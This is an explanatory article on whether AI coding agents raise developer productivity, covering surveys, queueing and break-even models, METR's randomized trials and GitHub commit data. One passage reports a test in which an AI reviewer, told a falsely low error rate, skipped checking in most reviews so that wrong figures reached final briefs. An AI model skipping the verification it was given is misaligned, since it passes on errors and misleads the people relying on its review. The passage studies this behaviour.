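Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) suggests that developers are choosing where to rely on AI. Of those who develop with AI, 67 percent use it to write code in areas they know, where they can spot mistakes. Only 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake would reach customers.

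Neither year's survey was a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells "verified" technical knowledge to companies as a way to make AI more trustworthy.

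### Why the answers differ

| Survey | When | Who answered | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relyea and colleagues (McKinsey) | May 2026 | Probably 173 directors and above | Their teams' productivity | 30% reported a fall |
| Yotzov and colleagues (NBER) | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives | Company sales per employee over three years | 89% no effect; roughly 5% at most reported a fall |
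| Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey) | May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in all kinds of work | Own productivity; company profit | 80% improved their own; 37% saw any profit from AI |
| JetBrains, via IT之家 | Published Nov 2026 | 28,945 developers | Own work | 73% of regular AI users more productive; 58% spend more time reviewing |
| Sonar, via @IT | Published Jan 2026 | Over 1,100 developers | Trust and checking | 96% lack full trust; 48% always check |
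| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Published July 2025 | Over 49,000 people, mostly developers | Trust; own productivity | 46% distrust accuracy; 52% more productive |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | June to Aug 2026 | 30,903 people, 14,304 on trust | When they trust AI | 48% when they can easily verify it |
| BCG, via Rogelberg | Reported in 2026 | 1,488 US workers | Own productivity, by number of AI tools | Higher with up to three tools, lower with four or more |

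Different samples explain only part of the disagreement. In McKinsey's State of AI survey, the 80 percent and 37 percent figures come from largely the same people, who answered once about themselves and once about their organizations.

Answers also vary with the respondent's position. Yotzov and colleagues asked around 3,000 US workers the same question about sales per employee, and the workers estimated that AI had raised it by 0.49 percent over three years. US executives estimated 0.24 percent. Engineers were also more positive than directors in the May survey. Workers may overrate tools that make their day easier, or executives may not see improvements that never reach the accounts. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, because every figure in the table is self-reported.

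Most of these results could be true of the same company. For example, a retailer might have 1,000 employees, including 50 engineers in five teams. Forty of the engineers say that AI makes them more productive. But two of the teams deliver fewer features than a year ago because changes wait longer for review, and the engineering director reports that team productivity has fallen. The finance director looks at sales per employee, which depend mostly on the shops, and reports no effect. The chief executive can't find any contribution from AI in the operating profit.

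## How faster coding can lower a team's output

If a coding agent halves the time engineers spend writing code and nothing else in the development cycle changes, the team can't produce less. For productivity to fall, another step has to take longer, or people have to spend hours on something that doesn't yet produce features. Some common explanations for disappointing results with AI show only why a gain might be small, not why 30 percent of the leaders in McKinsey's May survey reported a fall.

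### Coding is only part of the cycle

Suppose a feature takes 100 hours of work from request to release, and 30 of those hours are coding. An agent that doubles the speed of coding saves 15 hours, so the feature takes 85. The whole cycle is now about 18 percent faster (100 ÷ 85 ≈ 1.18).

The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the general argument in 1967, to show the limits of speeding up one part of a computer's work. Under Amdahl's law, if coding takes a share f of the cycle and becomes k times as fast, then

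speedup of the whole cycle = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

With f = 0.3, coding ten times as fast makes the cycle 1.37 times as fast. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the other 70 hours would remain, and the cycle would be only 1.43 times as fast.

In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, describe this effect from inside a large organization, where even a tenfold improvement in coding brought only modest gains across the whole cycle. The overall gain can be larger if AI speeds up the other steps too. For tasks with a measurable goal, such as faster database queries, the researchers report three times the engineering efficiency of agentic coding alone. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a team can also use agents to take on more routine work instead of finishing the same work sooner.

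Amdahl's law can't account for a loss, because it assumes that the other 70 hours stay the same. If reviewing and repairing the agent's code added more than 15 hours to those 70, an increase of about 21 percent, the feature would take longer than before.

Wasting the time that AI saves can't lower a team's output. At worst, it leaves output where it started. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* partly blames this waste for the lack of visible gains from AI in the UK.

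### Waiting for review

Faster coding usually sends more changes to review. Suppose that the online shop's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and that 8 arrive on an average day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average number of days a change spends in review, including the wait, is

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

This gives 1 ÷ (10 − 8), or half a day. If agents raise arrivals to 9.5 a day, it becomes 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5), or two days. This 19 percent rise in arrivals quadruples the time in review because work arrives unevenly. Reviewers with nothing to read on Monday can't save that time for Tuesday, when 15 changes come in. The busier they are on average, the fewer quiet spells they have to clear a backlog.

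The model assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around a fixed average, and that reviewers work through changes one at a time. Its results are long-run averages, which a real team might take weeks or months to reach.

Even with a longer review queue, the team produces more than before if engineers do other work while they wait, because the reviewers now complete 9.5 changes a day instead of 8. But about 19 changes are in review at any time instead of 4, and each customer waits longer for a fix. A director who judges productivity by how quickly a particular feature is released could reasonably report a fall.

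Waits can also grow even when the average change takes less work. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general queue, which accounts for variation in the work per task by multiplying the simple queue's wait by (1 + c²) ÷ 2, where c² is the variance divided by the square of the average. In the simple queue, c² equals 1. Suppose agents cut the average work per change by 10 percent but raise c² to 4, because most changes now take minutes and a few cause long repairs. With 8 arrivals a day, the average wait before anyone starts on a change rises from 0.40 to 0.58 days.

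Output falls once repairs take up enough of the reviewers' time. If they review their limit of 10 changes a day and 3 of those repair faults in earlier changes, only 7 are new. Before the team used agents, 8 a day were new, assuming none were repairs.

A long queue makes such faults more likely. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, even a perfectly rational reviewer checks less when the queue is long, because every minute spent on one change delays all the others. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of practitioners' comments, quotes one practitioner on engineers who have 200 AI-generated pull requests to review: "they're skimming, not reading".

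Agents help an overloaded team only if reviewing the agents' work and fixing the errors that reviewers miss takes less time than doing the work by hand. A change that needs 30 minutes of review and has a one-in-five chance of causing four hours of repairs takes the team 78 minutes on average. If the team could have made the change by hand in an hour, using the agent adds an average of 18 minutes to its workload.

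*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulates teams of eight developers who always have more work waiting. AI-generated code shortened the time from saved code to release by 13 percent where reviewers had spare capacity. Elsewhere it lengthened that time, sharply once reviewers could take on no more work. A team with weak engineering practices deployed more often, but all of the extra deployments were unplanned repairs. Using agents to fix failed tests and handle deployments shortened the time to release by 8 to 22 percent. The simulation shows that more code can fail to increase useful output, but not how often this happens in real companies.

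### When checking costs more than it saves

Even with no queue, an agent can cost an engineer time if its work takes long to check, as in the earlier example of the 60-minute bug fix. The break-even point can be calculated for any task. Let H be the hours a task takes by hand, S the hours she spends steering the agent, V the hours she spends checking its work, and p the chance that the work is usable. She always spends S + V. If the work isn't usable, she throws it away and does the task by hand, which takes another H. The hours she saves on average are

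H − (S + V + (1 − p)H) = pH − V − S

If H = 5, S = 1 and V = 2, the agent saves time only when 5p is greater than 3, so p has to be above 60 percent. Ten such tasks would take 50 hours by hand. With the agent they take:

| Chance that the work is usable | Steering and checking | Redoing by hand | Total | Tasks per hour, compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours | +25% |
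| 60% | 30 hours | 20 hours | 50 hours | No change |
| 40% | 30 hours | 30 hours | 60 hours | −17% |

Even at 40 percent, four of the ten tasks took three hours instead of five. An engineer who remembers those four could sincerely say that the agent made her faster.

Retrying with a new prompt doesn't change the break-even point. If she retries until the work is usable, and every attempt has the same chance of success, a task takes (S + V) ÷ p hours on average. At an 80 percent chance of success, that is 3.75 hours, compared with 4 if she gives up after one failure. At 40 percent, it is 7.5 hours, compared with 6 if she gives up after one failure and 5 if she never uses the agent.

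*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from many occupations, used the same formula, with the model's running time in place of steering. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109, so a model had to succeed about 27 percent of the time to break even. GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred to the expert's in 12.5 percent of cases, would have slowed the experts to 0.87 times their normal speed. GPT-5, at 39 percent, would have sped them up to 1.12 times their normal speed. Both models are now old, and the test is strict, because a model's work can be usable even when graders prefer the expert's.

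The formula is also pessimistic because it assumes that failed work is worthless. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculated the GPT-5 result and found that the speedup could range from 1.12 to about 3.6 times, depending on how much work a failed draft needs. In the five-hour example, if the engineer could always repair a failed attempt in two hours, she would save 2p hours per task and never lose time.

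The McKinsey senior partner Lari Hämäläinen gave a much lower threshold in September 2026. He said that if a task takes a person an hour and checking the agent's work takes six minutes, an agent that succeeds more than 10 percent of the time could begin to create value (Estrada, 2026, *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills*, Fortune). The same formula gives this threshold when steering time is left out. With H = 60, V = 6 and S = 0, the saving is 60p − 6 minutes, which is positive when p is above 10 percent. If the engineer also spends 12 minutes explaining the task and answering the agent's questions, the threshold rises to 30 percent.

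Most of the gap between 10 and 60 percent comes from checking, which takes 10 percent of the task's original time in Hämäläinen's example and 40 percent in the other example. A small fix with a reliable test may be similar to his example. The shop's discount bug is less similar, because the reviewer had to work out what the business wanted as well as whether the code worked.

Neither calculation includes AI charges, which Hämäläinen said can vary by a factor of up to 30 between runs of the same task. A charge equal to six minutes of the engineer's pay would raise his threshold from 10 to 20 percent.

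### Errors that checking misses

Both calculations also assume that checking catches every fault. When the agent's work is usable 80 percent of the time, it saves an hour per task. But suppose one task in ten now contains a fault that the engineer misses and that wouldn't have been there if she had written the code herself. The agent still saves time if such a fault takes less than 10 hours to trace and repair. If it takes 15, the average gain of an hour per task becomes a loss of half an hour.

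Lijo calls this threshold the "break-even defect cost", which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. He calculates it for an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and 84.5 percent got the right answer. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and 60 percent got it right. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point rise in errors gives about 47 minutes. If fixing a wrong answer took more than that much of a consultant's time, the client would have been better off without the AI.

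A team that trusts an agent too much can appear more productive while getting less done, because checking less looks like working faster. In a test by Lijo, one AI model reviewed financial briefs that another had drafted, with errors planted in 30 percent of them. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3 percent, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later. The result may not apply to people, but it is relevant to companies that have AI review AI-written code.

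A team can safely stop checking code changes only if it knows that errors are rare. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one change in 100 is faulty, it would first have to check about 300 changes in a row thoroughly and find no faults.

When an engineer saves time by skipping a check, a colleague may spend two days finding the fault after release. This could be another reason engineers in the May survey were more positive than directors.

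### Time spent learning and reorganizing

Productivity may also dip for a while as a team learns to use agents and changes how it works. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this happens with technologies that affect the whole economy, such as electricity, computers and AI. Companies have to train people and redesign their processes before they benefit from these technologies. The accounts include the hours spent on this work but not the value of the skills and processes it produces, so measured productivity dips and then rises, in the shape of a J.

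For example, a team that has 400 hours a month and needs 50 hours per feature delivers eight features a month. Agents cut the time per feature to 45 hours, but in the first month the team spends 80 hours on training and on writing the tests and instructions that agents need. In the remaining 320 hours it delivers about 7.1 features, 11 percent fewer than before it used agents. After that month, it delivers about 8.9 a month, 11 percent more than before.

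Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the dip mainly as a measurement error. The 80 hours created something useful that nobody counted as output. In the 2021 version of the paper, they estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 percent above the official level if such hidden investments in computer hardware and software were counted.

The losses can also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau survey data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. At first, each standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower productivity. When the paper tried to isolate the causal effect, it estimated much larger losses for businesses that could have gone either way on adopting AI. Inventories of unfinished goods rose and companies shed workers, which suggests that production itself was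 disrupted. Early adopters that survived grew faster later, on average. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. But the surveys covered 2017 and 2021, before coding agents existed, and factories differ from software teams in many ways.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of the productivity J-curve, because teams have the tools but haven't yet developed the specification and verification habits they need to go with them. That is plausible, but output doesn't have to fall when teams start learning. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), pull requests per developer rose by about 12 percent at adoption and doubled only after roughly nine months.

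The J-curve is also too easy to apply to any bad result unless someone specifies when productivity should recover. Electrification took a generation to raise productivity, so a consultant could cite it to tell a struggling software director to wait for years. McKinsey warns that the later gains "are not automatic".

### Code that slows later work

Faults and unnecessary complexity slow a team down gradually. The team speeds up when it starts using agents, then slows down as engineers and agents have to work with the code they produced earlier. Suppose that agents cut the time per feature by 20 percent, but each month's code makes all later work take 2 percent longer. After 12 months, a feature takes 0.8 × 1.02¹², or about 1.01, times as long as it did before the team used agents. Unless the team simplifies its code, features will keep taking longer.

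He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, found a similar pattern in open-source projects that adopted Cursor. The gain in speed faded after two months, while the code stayed more complex. They doubt that complexity explains all of the fade, because they estimate it would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. Some developers may have stopped using Cursor. Agents could reduce complexity if teams use them to simplify old code as well as to add new code.

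### Telling a temporary fall from a lasting one

| Mechanism | Expected course after adoption | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Coding is a small part of the cycle | A small gain and no fall | Coding time drops, other steps stay the same |
| Review queue | More changes, longer waits; a fall only if repairs crowd out new work | Reviewers near capacity, a growing share of repairs |
| Unreliable work that takes long to check | An immediate fall that lasts until the agent improves or the team gives it different tasks | Losses concentrated in tasks where agents often fail |
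| Learning and reorganizing | A fall, then a recovery past the old level | Hours spent on training and redesign, which later decline |
| Faults and complexity | A gain that fades and may turn into a fall | Similar tasks take longer each month, repairs increase |

A single survey can't separate these, because a team still learning to use an agent and a team struggling with a year of bad code would both report a fall. Researchers would have to follow the same teams for a year or more, starting before they adopted agents, and count finished features, hours and repairs. They would also have to keep counting teams that gave up on agents. Otherwise the average would rise as the worst cases dropped out, and the result would look like a J-curve even if no team had improved.

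Better models could produce the same illusion. If a new release raises the chance of usable work from 50 to 80 percent, the engineer with the five-hour task goes from losing half an hour to saving an hour without learning anything. Comparing teams that adopt the same model at different times would help separate the effect of learning from that of better models. If learning causes the dip, teams new to agents should go through it even with the latest model, while experienced teams using that model should not.

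## Controlled experiments with developers

McKinsey's May survey reported no comparison group of teams without AI, and companies without agents would make a poor one. Some companies may adopt agents because they are behind schedule, and would look less productive than their competitors even if the agents helped.

In a *randomized controlled trial*, researchers decide at random which developers may use AI, or on which tasks. Late projects, weak engineers and difficult tasks are then equally likely to end up in either group. Under the definition in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the tool rather than to pre-existing differences. The groups can still be uneven by chance, especially if they are small, and a confidence interval shows how much this could affect the result. The result applies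 only to the tools, people and tasks in the trial, and coding tools have often changed by the time researchers publish.

### Code completion at three companies

In the largest of these experiments, Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer each gave a random subset of their developers early access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined the data on 4,867 developers and found that Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26.08 percent. Microsoft's experiment began in September 2022 and Accenture's in July 2023, according to *(논문 요약) The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, a Korean summary of the paper, so the result concerns tools from before coding agents were in wide use.

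The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 46 percent. Results also varied from company to company. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

The companies designed and ran the experiments, and the researchers analyzed the data. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and so had an interest in a good result. Random assignment offers some protection against bias, but it can't fix a poor measure of output. A completed task was essentially a pull request, and a developer can split the same work into several pull requests. If the engineer who fixed the online shop's discount bug had submitted the new test and the corrected calculation separately, she would have been credited with two completed tasks instead of one.

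### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. It ran the trial that found the 19 percent slowdown cited by critics of McKinsey's earlier studies. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code.

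Each developer listed real bug fixes and features they wanted to work on, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Developers could use AI on 136 of the tasks they completed, but not on the other 110. Where AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none.

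Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet models. They used Cursor's agent on 55 percent of the AI-allowed tasks and its chat on 48 percent. The trial therefore tested a mix of chat and early agents from February to June 2025.

The developers reported their own working time on each task, including any changes they made after review. Most also recorded their screens, which provides a check on the self-reported times. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25 percent when measured from the recordings and 24 percent when measured from the developers' reports.

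On average, the AI-allowed tasks took 34 percent longer. Part of that was bad luck with the coin, because the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. The effect of AI on tasks of equal forecast difficulty is e^β − 1. The estimate was 19 percent more time, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent.

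The developers had expected AI to make them faster. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they forecast 76 minutes with it. After the trial they thought it had taken 80 minutes, but it had taken 119. Experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine learning researchers 62.

Press accounts often say the developers believed they were "20 percent faster". They believed they took 20 percent less time, which would mean completing 25 percent more tasks in a day. At the measured slowdown, they would complete 16 percent fewer.

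The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why. One possible reason is that a developer does each task only once, and so never sees how long it would have taken under the other condition.

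### Why the work may have taken longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations with the help of recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and may have kept using it where it slowed them down.
- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on tasks of a kind they had often done before.
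- The projects were large and complex, and developers said that AI coped worse with them.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions, and 56 percent of them said that they often had to make major changes to AI code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing everything away and writing the solution by hand.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working.

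The unreliability resembles the case in which developers spend more time steering and checking the AI than it saves them. On the recorded tasks with AI, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4 percent waiting for it.

Becker and colleagues also found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, several of which would have undermined the result. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24 percent longer with it, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the slowdown. Recordings of 54 tasks on which AI was forbidden showed only three cases of developers using it. The slowdown was 21 percent among developers who hadn't accidentally left any assigned tasks unfinished. Some tasks had not been reviewed when the study ended, but even extreme assumptions about the missing time gave slowdowns of 14 and 23 percent.

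The evidence on the other ten factors was unclear. For one of them, inexperience with the tools, the result depended on just two of the 16 developers. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work faster with AI, which suggested that the others just needed practice. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, corrected their earlier report and said they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. With both developers counted, the estimated gain for experienced users dropped from roughly 25 percent to about zero.

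Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows most developers down. Their participants were experts on old, complicated code, and someone starting a small project might gain a lot. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimates how much repeat trials could differ if effects varied as much as they do in medicine and economics. Tasks in such trials could take from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more. The reanalysis estimates a 66 to 79 percent probability that AI slows developers down on average, whereas most retellings of the trial present the slowdown as much more certain.

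The tools have also improved a great deal. METR's "time horizon" is the human working time required for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 19 percent slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and is now a historical result.

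### Newer agents and developers who won't work without them

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as open-source developers were taking up agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. A coin flip again decided whether developers could use AI on each task. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less, with a confidence interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

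Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. For the returning developers, though, the change from the first trial's 19 percent slowdown is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers' reluctance to work without AI affected who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to participate, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

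Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take equally long by hand. AI saves 5 percent of the time on six of them and 50 percent on the other four, for an average saving of 23 percent. If she keeps three of those four out of the experiment, the average saving on the remaining seven is only about 11 percent. Even with fair random assignment, the experiment would then understate the average saving across all ten tasks.

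An outside analysis of METR's data suggests the same. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent over all tasks and 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted AI would save the most time. If the withheld tasks were mostly of that kind, including them would have raised the average.

Some of the bias arose because METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made 20 hours of manual work less attractive. One developer also completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others had trouble saying how long a task took, because they worked on something else while the agent was running.

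The refusals are weaker evidence of a speedup than they seem. After the first trial, 69 percent of developers kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed the group down on average. Some said that working with AI took less effort. An engineer might therefore refuse to give up an agent because it makes her work easier, even if it doesn't save her time.

### One model against another

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task of making a program for fine-tuning an AI model run as fast as possible. Each had eight hours of active working time and a randomly assigned Anthropic model, either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which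 makes them 1.8 times as fast.

Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot had no group working by hand, so it doesn't show how much either model helped. Fable 5 would have left people slower than working without AI only if Opus 4.6 had made the job take more than 1.8 times as long as by hand. That seems unlikely for this job, because anyone can check an improvement by running the program and timing it. Many changes to a company's software are harder to check.

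The results of the trials that included work without AI are easier to compare in the same unit:

| Trial | Generation of tools | Tasks completed in the same time, compared with no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Code-completion assistant, 2022–23 | +26% | +6% to +46% |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Chat and early agents, February to June 2025 | −16% | −28% to −2% |
| Becker and colleagues, 2026: returning developers | Agents, late 2025 | +22% | −8% to +61% |
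| Becker and colleagues, 2026: new developers | Agents, late 2025 | +4% | −8% to +18% |

The only clear loss in the table comes from the early-2025 tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of agents, likewise describes the results of controlled experiments as mostly but not uniformly positive. These results don't refute McKinsey's 30 percent figure, because average gains like those with late-2025 agents can occur even when a large minority of developers become less productive.

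### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by an average of 39 percentage points, even though they had just finished that work. Directors in McKinsey's May survey had to judge the work of whole teams, probably over a longer period.

People's estimates also depend on what they think the question means. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. These estimates could both be right, because a researcher who builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast but gains almost nothing of value if the dashboard is of little use to the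 project.

METR had reasons to think even the answers about value were too high. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. They may have corrected their estimates towards the truth or overcorrected. A software director who has read about the 19 percent slowdown could also overcorrect and report a loss that didn't happen.

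Directors can miss a real fall in productivity or report one that didn't happen, which makes it hard to estimate the true share of falls from McKinsey's figure. If 20 of 100 directors run teams that became less productive, 14 of them notice, and 16 of the other 80 wrongly report a fall, the survey result is 30 percent. The result is also 30 percent if productivity fell for 50 directors, only 25 of them notice, and five of the other 50 wrongly report a fall. These numbers are invented, and METR's trials can't supply real ones because they tested developers on their own tasks.

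### From one task to a whole company

Even a perfectly accurate trial of single tasks would leave out much of what determines a company's output. Rush told Davison that the 2025 study covered only time savings, which are one aspect of productivity. METR counted the developer's hours on a task, including changes after review, but not the reviewer's hours. A trial could therefore show a speedup even if the reviewer spent as much extra time as the developer saved. Some loss of this kind may be common, because *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that gains in coding at 718 firms were not fully reflected in the software they produced.

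Timing single tasks can also make agents look less useful than they are. An engineer who supervises three agents at once may spend longer on each task and still finish more in a week. She may also take on a valuable project she would never have attempted by hand, and so would never have put on a list of tasks to be done with or without AI.

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of research on coding assistants, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five. Wittig and Mailach concluded that AI can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet allow a simple answer that holds in every context.

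To test the 30 percent claim directly, researchers would have to randomly assign agents to whole teams and count what each team delivered. That would be difficult now. METR has considered having each developer work either always or never with AI, but expects that even fewer people would take part and the results would be less precise.

In a different kind of study, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees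 had answered with little thought and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Amdahl's law could reconcile the two figures. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. But this was not a randomized trial, and the pace at which AI models improve is an unusual measure of a company's output. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

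## Records of code and releases

Programmers' tools record most changes to a program. Each *commit*, or saved set of changes, is labeled with its author and time. The *repository*, where the project's files and history are stored, usually has a log of pull requests, reviews and releases. Researchers can use these logs to follow the same people for years without relying on their memories. They still have to work out who started using AI and when, and estimate what those people would have produced without it.

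### The study behind the 180 and 30 percent

In the passage that the press quoted, the Outlook credits its figures of 180 percent more coding activity and 30 percent more releases only to "one study". Both figures match those in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an NBER working paper published in May. The paper covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code.

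The paper covers code completion in 2022 and two kinds of agents in 2025. Some agents, such as Claude Code, work while the developer watches. Others, such as OpenAI's Codex, can work on a task unsupervised and return a finished pull request. Demirer and colleagues used Microsoft's usage logs and traces in public repositories, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads, to find out when each developer started using the tools. They then followed the developers' public work for 30 weeks.

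The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time one year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. But anything else that changed between the two years then counts as an effect of the tool. As a check, they made the same comparison for developers who took up Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Commits rose by 23 percent in that group, far less than after developers adopted agents. Developers may tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, but that probably explains only a small part of the larger increase with agents.

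These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| What increased | Code completion | Agents under supervision | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

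The 180 percent is the sum of the three effects on commits (36 + 109 + 34 = 179), and the 30 percent is the sum of the two effects on releases. Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of code completion on people who adopted it in 2022 and the effects of agents on people who adopted them in 2025. They didn't follow anyone from no AI to all three kinds of tool. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the last column has no figure for releases because those agents can't release software themselves. Releases by the people who used them count towards the 20 percent.

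### Why fewer releases per commit is not lower productivity

If commits rise to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times, releases per commit fall by about 54 percent (1.3 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.46). But commits are a step toward a release, and the main input is the developer's time. If a developer used to work 40 hours a week, her releases per hour would have fallen only if she now worked more than 52. Demirer and colleagues have no data on hours, but an average increase of that size seems unlikely.

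The 30 percent also has a wide 95 percent interval, from about 21 to 40 percent, if the errors in its two parts are independent. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had released something in the weeks before adopting an agent, which left about 14,000 of the roughly 121,000 adoptions. The figure therefore excludes developers who released their first program with an agent's help.

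The effect on releases also varied by tool. Developers who adopted Claude Code made 29 percent more releases. Those who adopted Codex made 0.2 percent more, with an interval from about −8 to +9 percent, although their own commits rose by 94 percent. Many Codex adopters could have released less than before even though the average barely changed, so this is one of the few results in the paper that could fit with widespread falls. The near-zero average could also come from small random changes in both directions, since most people release software rarely.

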